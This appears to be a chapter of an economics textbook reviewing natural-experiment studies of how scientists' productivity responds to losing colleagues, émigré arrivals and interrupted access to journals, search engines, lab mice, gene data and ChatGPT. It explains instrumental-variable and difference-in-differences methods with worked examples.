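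German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18 per cent) in 1933 and 1934. Those 41 had produced 47 per cent of the 224 professors' recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, the most famous mathematician at Göttingen, how mathematics was doing there without its Jews, and Hilbert answered that there was really none any more.

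This unevenness makes a comparison possible. Göttingen lost its professors because of their ancestry or politics, which had nothing to do with whether its students were about to do better or worse. The affected departments were larger and more distinguished than the others, but difference-in-differences removes any gap that stays fixed over time. The government also restricted student numbers, but it did so at every university, and Waldinger compared students who finished in the same year. The effect on departments lasted until his data end in 1938, partly because the state had formally retired the professors it dismissed and did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair.

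### Using the dismissals as an instrument

Waldinger wanted to estimate the effect of faculty quality, which is different from the effect of a dismissal. To score each professor's quality, he counted the citations that their 1925–1932 articles in leading journals received over the next 50 years, then divided by eight. A mathematician with two such articles, cited ten and six times, scores (10 + 6)/8 = 2. A department's quality is the average score of its members. Because the scores use only work from before 1933, a department's quality changes only when somebody joins or leaves.

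Comparing students at strong and weak departments would mislead, because the most able students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates. Waldinger therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the cause of interest for reasons unrelated to the outcome and affects the outcome only through that cause. His instrument for faculty quality was the fall in each department's average score caused by the dismissals. He first predicted each department's quality from this fall, then related students' outcomes to the predicted quality instead of the actual quality. This excludes differences in quality that arose because good students and good professors sought each other out.

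With one instrument and one cause, the two stages reduce to a division:

effect of quality = (effect of dismissals on students) / (effect of dismissals on quality)

Suppose the dismissals lowered quality by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely departments differ) and lowered the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal by 6.5 percentage points. A change of one standard deviation in quality would then change that share by 6.5/0.5 = 13 percentage points.

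Dismissals also left more students for each remaining professor, so students might have suffered from overcrowding. Waldinger used a separate instrument for the student–faculty ratio. He could separate its effect from that of faculty quality because the dismissals did not always lower quality. In ten of the 18 departments that lost someone, the average quality score rose because those who left had been cited less than those who stayed. Cologne, for example, lost two of its six mathematicians, but its average rose.

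The study covers 690 students who earned doctorates between 1923 and 1938.

| Outcome | Average student | Effect of one standard deviation of faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and the careers used to estimate them run into the 1980s. The hardest condition to defend is that the dismissals affected students only through the size and quality of the faculty. A student whose supervisor left for Turkey halfway through a dissertation lost time and a personal advocate as well as a well-cited teacher, and the division above counts all of this as an effect of quality. The persecution of Jewish students could also account for part of the effects, since these students may have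 gathered in departments with Jewish professors, but leaving them out did not change Waldinger's results.

### Why students suffered and colleagues did not

Waldinger then studied the professors who stayed in Germany, in *Peer effects in science* (2012). Using data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, he compared those whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had not. He found no evidence that the number or quality of local colleagues affected a scientist's output, even when the colleagues lost were very eminent.

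His explanation, in an early version of *Peer Effects in Science*, is that young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. A doctoral student relies on the department for a topic, criticism and an introduction to employers, while an established professor can get ideas and criticism by post. In the same version, professors' output did depend strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked.

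This fits the evidence from deaths better than it first appears to. After a star scientist died, coauthors' output fell, and whether they worked at the star's institution made no detectable difference. Losing a colleague seems to harm a scientist's work mainly when the two worked on the same questions, and most of a professor's departmental colleagues work on different ones.

An expulsion removes less than a death does, because a mathematician who had fled to New York could still write to former colleagues. A finding of no net effect may also result from two effects that cancel out. The professors who stayed had fewer people to consult, but also less competition for students, equipment and promotion.

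### Losing people and losing buildings

A department's output can fall sharply even if its remaining members stay as productive as before. Suppose ten professors each write two papers a year. If two leave and nobody replaces them, the department's output falls by 20 per cent, from 20 papers a year to 16.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares this kind of loss with the destruction of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing a tenth of its buildings and facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. The dismissal of stars did much more damage, which Waldinger attributes to their key role in attracting other successful scientists. A star may therefore have no measurable effect on existing colleagues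 but still determine who joins the department over the next 20 years. A study limited to existing colleagues would not detect that.

A university cannot decide how to spend its money from the four-to-one ratio alone, because a tenth of a department's scientists and a tenth of its buildings do not cost the same to replace. The dismissed scientists were also better than average, at least in mathematics, so a department that lost a tenth of its staff to the dismissals lost more than a tenth of its work. In a summary for the Impact of Social Sciences blog, Waldinger warns that research now depends far more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, and that it is not entirely clear how much the historical results can inform current policy.

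Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing from foreign institutions, and 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. Because Ukraine lost people and buildings at the same time, we cannot tell from the national total how much each loss contributed. The two effects are easier to separate in Germany, where the dismissals came years before the bombing and hit different departments.

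### Two separate traditions in mathematics

Borjas and Doran's study of arrivals relies on the long isolation of Soviet mathematics. From 1922 the Soviet state controlled which foreigners its scientists could write to, where they could publish and whether they could travel. In 1936 the authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian.

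Behind this barrier, early differences that arose by chance had lasting effects on each country's strengths. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow around probability and drew in students such as Vladimir Arnold, who solved one of Hilbert's problems and founded a new branch of topology. The United States had no equivalent pair, but the students of John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard made the topology of manifolds an American strength. Money and politics also mattered. Soviet universities could not afford much computing, and a mathematician who had been in contact with Soviet colleagues since the 1960s told Borjas and Doran that statistics was dangerous there because it meant handling sensitive data.

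Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Across all fields, Americans published about three times as much. Nobody had chosen a specialism in anticipation of the border opening, because experts on both sides thought the Soviet system was stable until shortly before it collapsed.

Of the 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated, and 336 of those settled in the United States. They were few beside the 29,392 Americans in the study, but they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. The émigrés' share of papers published in the United States reached about 12 per cent in the ten most Soviet fields and stayed below 4 per cent in the ten most American ones.

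They brought new ideas with them. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years until he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose group had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers written before 1990, many of them long available in translation, received about 40 per cent more of Americans' citations than the earlier trend predicted.

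### Measuring exposure by overlap

No American mathematician was simply treated or untreated. Borjas and Doran instead gave each one a degree of exposure, according to how closely the fields of his or her earlier papers matched the fields of Soviet papers. One of their three measures is an index of similarity:

Dᵢ = 1 − ½ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − sⱼ|

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of mathematician i's papers in field j, and sⱼ is the share of all Soviet papers in that field. Suppose there are only three fields, and Soviet papers are 50 per cent differential equations, 40 per cent probability and 10 per cent statistics. An American whose papers are 60 per cent differential equations and 40 per cent probability differs from the Soviet shares by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so D = 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. A statistician with 10 per cent of her papers in probability and 90 per cent in statistics differs by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so D = 1 −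 1.6/2 = 0.2. The other two measures are the correlation between the two sets of shares and an index that gives more weight to the largest Soviet fields.

The estimating equation is a difference-in-differences with the yes-or-no treatment replaced by this degree of exposure:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + θ(Afterₜ × Overlapᵢ) + Xᵢₜβ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the number of papers mathematician i published in year t. As in the equation for subfields, each year has a constant (δₜ), and so does each unit, which here is a mathematician (αᵢ). Xᵢₜ contains years of experience, because output changes over a career, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. Afterₜ is 1 from 1992 onwards. θ is the change in annual output for a mathematician with complete overlap, relative to one with none.

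Borjas and Doran checked for spillovers to the less exposed mathematicians by looking at references. In the ten most American fields, only 5 per cent of references were to articles in Soviet-dominated fields, so mathematicians in the American fields probably had little direct use for the new ideas.

### What exposed Americans lost

When overlap is measured by correlation, θ is −0.133 papers a year, which means that a mathematician with perfect overlap would lose about 2.2 papers over the 17 years to 2008 compared with one whose correlation was zero. Elsewhere, Borjas and Doran give the average correlation for American thesis advisers as 0.09. At that level, the loss would be about 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent of the 6.8 papers that the average American wrote in the period. Their description of the full 2.2 papers, about a third of that output, as the average American's loss is therefore too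 strong.

The most exposed Americans did lose a lot. Before 1990, the quarter with the highest similarity had been publishing slightly more each year and the quarter with the lowest slightly less. Afterwards, the first group's output fell steeply, while the second group's continued roughly as before. The earlier trends were not parallel, but they favoured the exposed group, which would tend to hide a loss rather than create the appearance of one. Soviet-style fields might also have lost funding or attention when the Cold War ended, but Borjas and Doran obtained almost the same estimate when they accounted for this by adding a separate constant for every field in every year.

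The most exposed quarter also wrote fewer highly cited papers. Borjas and Doran report in their text that papers in the top 5 per cent by citations fell by 20.4 per cent, but in their table that coefficient belongs to the top 10 per cent. The model uses logarithms, so the coefficient means a fall of about 18 per cent for the top 10 per cent, and the equivalent fall for the top 5 per cent is about 15 per cent. Exposed Americans who wrote with an émigré had no such decline, but no gain either. The émigrés chose their coauthors, so this does not show that working with an émigré protected anybody.

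Early-career mathematicians suffered most. After the Soviets arrived, among mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, those whose research overlapped perfectly with the Soviets' were about three times as likely to stop publishing in any given year as those with no overlap. For mathematicians with 20 or more years' experience, the estimated effect of overlap was close to zero when Borjas and Doran measured overlap by correlation. Exposed mathematicians also changed institutions more often, usually moving to less productive ones.

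In both sets of studies, students seem to have depended heavily on what happened to the people who trained them. Doctoral students with a Soviet adviser later published about 0.23 more papers a year than other students, but only 3 per cent of students had one. Students of exposed American advisers published less than they otherwise would have. By Borjas and Doran's rough calculation, the average student gained 0.007 papers a year from the first effect and lost 0.038 from the second.

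### How individuals can lose while the total stays the same

A loss to each exposed mathematician does not mean that mathematics as a whole lost anything. Suppose 100 Americans work in a field and publish one paper each, and ten émigrés arrive who publish two papers each. The effect on the Americans and on the field's total output depends on how many papers the journals have room for.

| | Americans' papers | Émigrés' papers | Total | Fall per American |
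|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the émigrés arrive | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| Journal space stays fixed | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Journals make room for 10 more papers | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Journals make room for 20 more papers | 100 | 20 | 120 | 0% |

With fixed space, a study of the Americans finds a 20 per cent loss and a study of the field finds no change. Both are correct, because the émigrés' output displaces an equal amount of the Americans' output. The rate of displacement is the Americans' loss divided by the émigrés' output, which is 20/20 = 100 per cent in the second row and 10/20 = 50 per cent in the third.

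Borjas and Doran estimated the real total in two ways. First, they predicted each American's output after 1992 from how careers usually progressed before then. Second, they used the equation above with the effect of overlap set to zero. The table gives papers per year, rounded, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
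| Americans' actual papers | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Émigrés' papers | 371 | 432 |
| Change in the total | −236 | +284 |
| 95% interval for the change | −607 to +135 | −42 to +610 |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers replaced those the Americans would have written and added little to the total. But the two estimates imply very different rates of displacement. In the first, Americans wrote 607 fewer papers a year while the émigrés wrote 371, a rate of about 160 per cent. In the second, Americans wrote 149 fewer while the émigrés wrote 432, a rate of about 34 per cent. Given the margins of error, both estimates are compatible with full displacement, and the second is also compatible with no displacement.

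The predictions were also wrong for the least exposed quarter of Americans, for whom they should have been most reliable. This group published 1,253 papers a year in the 1990s, compared with the 901 predicted from their earlier careers. That error of about 350 papers a year is almost as large as the émigrés' entire output. The evidence that exposed Americans published less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the total barely grew.

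Total citations rose by an estimated 4 per cent, well within the margin of error, so the quality of the work may have improved slightly or not at all. Borjas and Doran caution against treating even a small rise as a benefit, because a proof stays true forever, and the less interesting theorems that displaced Americans never published might have led somebody to more important ones.

### Scarce jobs, scarce pages and a move to other fields

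Crowding out requires scarcity, and jobs in mathematics were scarce. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the number at the leading research departments fell slightly. Citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired faculty in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American doctorates reached 12 per cent. Harvard's president and its chair of mathematics asked 54 foundations for money to help place Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

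Competition for journal space could cause the same losses even in countries where no émigré had arrived, so Borjas and Doran compared countries. If jobs are the constraint, exposed mathematicians should lose most in countries that took in many émigrés. If journal space is the constraint, losses should be larger where mathematicians publish in the same journals as the rest of the world. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger in both kinds of country. The journal result was less certain, because it was statistically clear with only two of the three measures of overlap.

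Individual countries fit the pattern only loosely. India received only eight émigrés, yet its exposed mathematicians lost nearly as much as the Americans did, which competition for local jobs cannot explain. Israel received 122, equal to 12 per cent of its existing mathematicians, but its estimated loss was smaller than the Americans' and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two explanations together account for about 80 per cent of the variation among the ten largest countries, but ten countries are very few for such a test.

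In *Cognitive Mobility*, a later paper on the same event, Borjas and Doran found that some American mathematicians moved away from the fields that had received many Soviet émigrés. Roughly the reverse happened in the life sciences, where outsiders moved into a star's field after the star died. Diaconis's experience suggests that the mathematicians might have moved towards the émigrés' fields if the new ideas had helped them more than the competition hurt them.

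Such moves are spillovers, and because of them a comparison between fields would exaggerate how far the émigrés' fields fell behind. Borjas and Doran avoid this error in their main estimates by following individuals, counting their papers in every field and assigning exposure based on their work before 1990.

### German chemists and American patents

The German Jewish chemists who came to the United States appear to have had the opposite effect. By 1944, roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had fled the Nazis, including about 2,400 academics. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares patenting by American inventors in the émigré chemists' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patents in the émigrés' fields rose by 31 per cent relative to the comparison fields. Chemistry suits this kind of study because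 patents protect chemical inventions unusually well, so patent counts capture much of what chemists invent.

Using other German chemists' fields as the comparison removes the problem that German chemists in general may have worked on more promising questions than American ones. But selection among the émigrés could still bias the comparison. Only some of the chemists who lost their posts reached the United States, and American employers may have preferred people whose fields were about to grow. Patents would then have risen in those fields even if the émigrés had not come. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because antisemitism was widespread in American universities in the 1930s and the posts open to Jewish chemists may have been in fields that others were leaving.

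Moser and colleagues used the pre-1933 fields of dismissed German chemists as an instrument for the fields of the émigrés. The chemists were dismissed because of their ancestry or politics, and they had chosen their fields before anyone knew that they would have to leave. A field with many dismissals was more likely to have émigrés in America, whatever American employers thought of its prospects. Estimates using this instrument confirmed a substantial increase in patenting.

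The instrument is valid only if the dismissals affected American patents solely through the émigrés. But the dismissals also weakened German chemistry in these fields, and American inventors might have taken advantage of that even if every dismissed chemist had gone to Britain. Some of the 31 per cent could therefore reflect the weakening of German chemistry rather than the émigrés' teaching or ideas.

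### Why one field grew and the other did not

The two results conflict less than the headline figures suggest, because the studies count different people. Borjas and Doran followed Americans who were already publishing before 1990. Moser and colleagues counted patents by all American inventors, including those new to the émigrés' fields. When they looked at individual inventors, they found that the émigrés had attracted new researchers to their fields but had not made the existing ones more productive. Neither wave of émigrés, then, provides good evidence that the people already working in a field gained.

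The difference lies in the newcomers, whom the mathematics data cover poorly. Borjas and Doran's total adds the émigrés' papers to those of Americans active before 1990, so it omits everyone who started publishing later. If the Soviets had inspired a generation of students to take up integral equations, the total would not include those students' papers. The results for doctoral students make a large gain of this kind unlikely, since the average student seems to have become slightly less productive. But those results measure output per student, not how many students chose Soviet-style fields.

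Limits on the number of jobs and journal pages probably explain part of the contrast. A university that hires a Soviet topologist usually has one fewer post for an American, and a journal that prints his paper has fewer pages for others. The patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants, and a chemical company can hire more chemists if their inventions sell. The comparison between countries supports this explanation for mathematics. But a shortage of academic jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because American universities also had few posts to offer in the 1930s. Patents presumably grew anyway because companies did much of the inventing.

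The results also depend on what each study counts. Journals limit the number of papers in the short run, so a paper count would show some displacement even if mathematicians had learned a great deal from one another. Patent counts have no such limit, but comparing fields can exaggerate growth when inventors switch fields. Suppose the émigré fields and the comparison fields each start with 100 patents, and inventors responsible for 13.4 patents move from the comparison fields to the émigré fields. The émigré fields then have 113.4 patents and the comparison fields 86.6. The ratio is 1.31, a relative rise of 31 per cent, although the total number of patents has not changed. To find out how much of the growth was new, we would need to know what the newcomers to the émigré fields had patented before they moved, and whether anyone replaced them in their old fields.

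## Interrupted access to papers, materials and tools

Émigré scientists bring ideas, but they also bring students and compete for jobs, so it is hard to say how much of their effect comes from the ideas. Some events change what scientists can use without moving the scientists themselves. For example, a war delays the post, a government blocks a website, or a company drops its restrictions on a laboratory mouse. Economists can then compare people who depended on the affected input with similar people who did not. They can also compare that input with similar ones whose availability stayed the same.

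Without such an event, the value of an input is hard to separate from the quality of the people who use it. Papers that cite the best recent research are more likely to become highly cited. But a column on VoxEU points out that this could happen simply because very productive scientists mostly cite one another, as the physicists behind quantum mechanics did in the 1920s and 1930s.

### The break in international science after 1914

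The First World War divided the leading scientific countries into two camps, with Britain, France and later the United States on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of international associations and many conferences until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this separation to estimate how much scientists depend on the best recent work.

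Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, and the stamps provide one measure of the loss of access. Before World War I, a leading German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Delays grew much less for journals from Allied countries. *Nature* took 10 days to arrive before the war and 27 days during it. Scientists also held far fewer large international congresses, with 443 between 1900 and 1914 and seven between 1915 and 1918.

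References to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to references to research from the author's own country. Authors might have omitted enemy work out of hostility rather than ignorance. Iaria and colleagues checked this by looking at citations to foreign research from before the war, which did not drop. A French chemist who refused to cite Germans would presumably have stopped citing their older papers too. Scientists in neutral countries also went on citing foreign work as before.

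### Comparing scientists by what they used to read

The war affected all scientists in both camps, so Iaria and colleagues compared them by how often pre-war papers in their field and country had cited frontier research from the other camp. They mainly defined frontier research as the 1 per cent of papers in each field with the most citations to date. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32 per cent of American biochemists' frontier references were to work from what became the enemy camp, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists.

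The estimating equation has the same form as the one Borjas and Doran used for Soviet mathematics, with two kinds of exposure instead of one:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁(Afterₜ × Outsideᵢ) + β₂(Afterₜ × Insideᵢ) + Xᵢₜθ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of papers scientist i published in leading journals in year t, measured in standard deviations for the field. Outsideᵢ is the share of all recent references in the scientist's field and country that were to frontier research from the other camp. Insideᵢ is the share that were to frontier research from foreign countries in the scientist's own camp. The baseline is scientists who relied on frontier research from their own country. The constants αᵢ and δₜ have the same role as before, and Xᵢₜ contains career age and reliance on less-cited research. The data cover the years 1905 to 1930 for 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914.

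The estimate of β₁ is −1.73. American biochemists relied on the other camp more than American biologists did, by about 6 per cent of all references, so the implied loss is 1.73 × 0.06, or about 0.1 standard deviations. In biochemistry that means 0.15 fewer papers a year, a fall of 33 per cent. Italian physicists had depended on the other camp more than almost anyone, and their output fell by 55 per cent relative to a field that had cited frontier work only from home.

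Besides delaying the post, the war had other effects that could have hit the same fields. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared scientists within the same broad field, camp and year. They also excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and controlled for each country's war deaths. Using more than 6,500 obituaries, they found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. The main estimate changed little in these checks. Before 1914 the exposed scientists had been gaining on the others, which would tend to hide a loss.

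The evidence for a difference between enemy and friendly countries is weaker. An English physicist who read French work should have lost less than one who read German work, and the estimate for friendly countries (β₂) is about half the estimate for enemy countries (β₁) and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is not significant either in the main version (p = 0.14). The study therefore gives better evidence that losing foreign frontier research was harmful than that the harm came only from losing enemy research.

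### How much the very best papers mattered

Iaria and colleagues repeated the analysis with wider definitions of the frontier, and the estimate of β₁ shrank each time. They conclude that scientists who relied on top 1 per cent research lost about twice as much as those who relied on top 3 per cent research. However, β₁ is the loss per unit of reliance, and a wider definition covers more references. The last column below therefore shows each estimate multiplied by the average share of references that went to frontier work from the other camp.

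| Definition of frontier research | Estimate of β₁ | Average share of references | Implied average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | −1.73 | 1.3% | 0.022 |
| Top 3 per cent | −0.78 | 2.9% | 0.023 |
| Top 5 per cent | −0.38 | 4.0% | 0.015 |

The average scientist's loss is thus about the same under the first two definitions. Since the top 3 per cent includes the top 1 per cent, this suggests that losing access to the papers ranked just below the top 1 per cent did little extra damage. This supports the conclusion about a narrow frontier, although the margins of error are wide.

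The losses also appear in measures of originality. The war distorted citations, so Iaria and colleagues judged the quality of wartime papers by nominations for the Nobel Prize, which neutral Sweden awards. In fields that relied heavily on the other camp, a scientist's chance of publishing nomination-worthy work in a given year fell by 0.001, from a pre-war level of 0.001. This implies that the chance fell to about zero, but the estimate rests on only 234 nominees. Exposed scientists also introduced fewer new words in their titles, and fewer that later appeared in American patents. One such word was "magnetron", a device now found in microwave ovens, which appeared in 997 patents.

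Scientists who were more productive than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, measured in absolute terms such as the number of papers. The less productive half lost more relative to their prewar output. The claim that the best scientists benefit most from access therefore holds for absolute output but not for percentage changes.

By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, yet the exposed scientists had not recovered their relative position by 1930. Although scientists could get the journals again, they still cited the other camp's recent work far less after the boycott ended than before the war, so the interruption was not really over. The exposed scientists' failure to recover therefore doesn't show that a temporary loss of access does permanent damage.

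### Google leaves China

A search engine makes papers easier to find, though it does not supply them. Google had about 40 per cent of the Chinese search market at the end of 2009, and the Chinese company Baidu had most of the rest. In January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese results. The dispute with the government escalated, and from 30 June users in mainland China could no longer reach Google's main services. Shortly before, the journal *Nature* had surveyed almost 800 Chinese researchers, and more than 80 per cent said they used Google to find academic papers.

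Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared economists in mainland China with economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where Google remained available. They chose economics because economists need little equipment and publish almost entirely in journals. After Google withdrew from the mainland, economists' publications there fell by about 28 per cent and their citations by about 30 per cent relative to the comparison group, both adjusted for the number of coauthors.

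| Group of mainland economists | Fall in publications | Fall in citations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 30% |
| With foreign coauthors | 20% | 22% |
| Top quarter by earlier citations per paper | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Bottom of the same ranking | 20% | Not significant |

Economists who could not find recent foreign work seem to have written fewer papers of roughly the same quality. If the citation measure is a total, as it appears to be, citations per paper fell by only 3 per cent (0.70/0.72 = 0.97), and for the top quarter they rose slightly. Hussinger and Palladini had expected citations to fall partly because these economists would write less novel papers, but their figures give this little support.

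Economists with foreign coauthors had smaller losses, which fits the idea that colleagues abroad passed on what a search would have found. But economists choose their coauthors, and economists with contacts abroad probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as where they had trained.

A fall of 28 per cent is surprisingly large. American biochemists, who had waited more than a year for German journals, suffered a similar loss, whereas the Chinese economists could still read any paper they could find. Part of the fall may have come from something else that changed in mainland universities but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, since the difference-in-differences estimate would include that effect too. Economics papers often take years to go from first draft to print, so a loss caused by poorer searching should build up slowly, and a sharp fall in the first year would suggest another cause.

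Economists also disagree about when access ended. Hussinger and Palladini use 2010, when Google's search engine became unavailable in China, while other researchers use 2014, by which time China had lost all of Google's services. Suppose that an economist's output falls from 10 papers a year to 7 in 2010 and stays there, that output elsewhere is constant, and that the data begin in 2007. Dating the event to 2010 gives the correct fall of 30 per cent. Dating it to 2014 counts four years of reduced output as "before", which lowers the earlier average to 8.3 papers and the estimated fall to about 16 per cent.

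### Opening access to mice and gene sequences

Access can also improve suddenly. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two important kinds of genetically engineered mice. One, the OncoMouse, is prone to cancer, and the other uses a method called Cre-lox to switch off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont limited how academic laboratories could share the mice and claimed rights over some of the laboratories' discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the NIH that removed most of these restrictions for academic research.

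*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked each mouse to the paper that first described it. It compared the change in citations to papers on DuPont's mice after the agreements with the change for papers on mice that the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research increased significantly, and much of the growth came from new lines of work. A study of only the laboratories already using the mice would have missed some of this growth, because easing restrictions mainly helps the people they had kept out.

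Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the gene sequences held by Celera, a company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera sold access to its data and restricted what buyers could do with them. Its restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced that gene too, which took two years at most. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start, and found that the restrictions reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by 20 to 30 per cent. Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so she also followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public.

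Both studies track a research input rather than the researchers who use it, so displacement could exaggerate their results. A geneticist put off by Celera's terms, for example, could have switched to a freely available gene. Displacement could have the same effect when economists compare the émigrés' research fields with others.

Hussinger and Palladini caution that gaining and losing the same amount of access need not have equal and opposite effects. People keep what they learned from an input after they lose it, but they have to learn how to use a new one.

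### Three answers from one ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot, responded to those concerns. The block gave economists a chance to measure ChatGPT's value to programmers, because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public record of what they do and when.

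The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared within three weeks and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Fourteen months later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more developers and broader measures of output and found no significant overall effect. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) examined a much longer period and found a fall of 6.4 per cent.

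| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 8,000 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 2 working days before, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main outcome | Published a software release that day | Did any productive work that day | Projects started, code added and changes proposed |
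| Result | Down 50% | No clear change | Down 6.4% |

The 50 per cent figure in the first version refers to releases, finished versions of a program that others can download. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation had a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The reported standard error gives a 95 per cent interval for the reduction of roughly a tenth to nine tenths of all releases. The same developers showed no significant change on three broader measures of activity, and developers without an affiliation showed none on any of the four. If the ban had done nothing and these eight tests had been independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been about one in three.

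In the second version, about 23 per cent of developers did some productive work on a given day. The estimated effect of the ban on this share was +0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to +2.1. Developers closed about a third fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes), though the starting rate was very low. Less experienced developers became roughly 10 per cent more likely to do some work in the first two business days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they were slow to recognise and correct.

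Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse for novices, whose productivity gained most from having ChatGPT. They argue that a few days cannot show the effect of losing a tool, because programmers design, write, test and revise software over weeks. They also report that developers' take-up of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, knowledge sharing, including reviews and discussions, rose by 9.6 per cent.

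The longer period is probably better for measuring output, but it gives local events such as exams and project deadlines more time to affect Italy differently from France or Portugal. The end of the ban helps distinguish the effects of these events from those of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT caused the changes, each outcome should fall when access ends and rise when it returns, and few local events would follow the same dates. Even a convincing estimate would apply only to ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 and to people who were already using it.

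### Workarounds, short interruptions and choice of outcome

Most interruptions are incomplete. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy after the ban. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code, kept working throughout. A study that counts every developer in Italy as treated therefore estimates

observed effect = share of people who lose the input × average effect on those people

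Suppose 30 per cent of developers used ChatGPT and half of them kept access through a VPN, so 15 per cent of all developers lost it. If their output fell by 20 per cent, output across all developers would fall by 0.15 × 20 = 3 per cent, assuming everyone had been equally productive. To recover the effect on those who lost access, we would divide 3 by 0.15, the same method Waldinger used for the Nazi dismissals. We can't convert any of the three Italian estimates this way without knowing how many developers used ChatGPT and how many evaded the ban.

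People who get around a ban are unlikely to be typical. Experienced programmers can set up a VPN more easily than novices, so a comparison of the two groups may partly reflect who still had access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky doubt that this explains their results, because experienced developers closed fewer issues during the ban. Some employers also forbid VPNs on work computers, which could make the ban more effective in offices than at home.

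Workarounds can also make an effect look too large. A developer who spends two hours of an eight-hour day setting up a VPN loses a quarter of that day's work, however useful ChatGPT is. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky explained the fall in much this way, which would account for the quick recovery. If so, the 50 per cent fall measures the disruption from a sudden interruption and is almost no guide to the tool's value. In China, workarounds are more likely to make the effect look too small. Hussinger and Palladini cite a 2015 survey of 371 people at Tsinghua University in which 26 per cent said they could regularly get round the government's blocks. If economists did the same, the effect of losing Google entirely would be even larger than 28 per cent.

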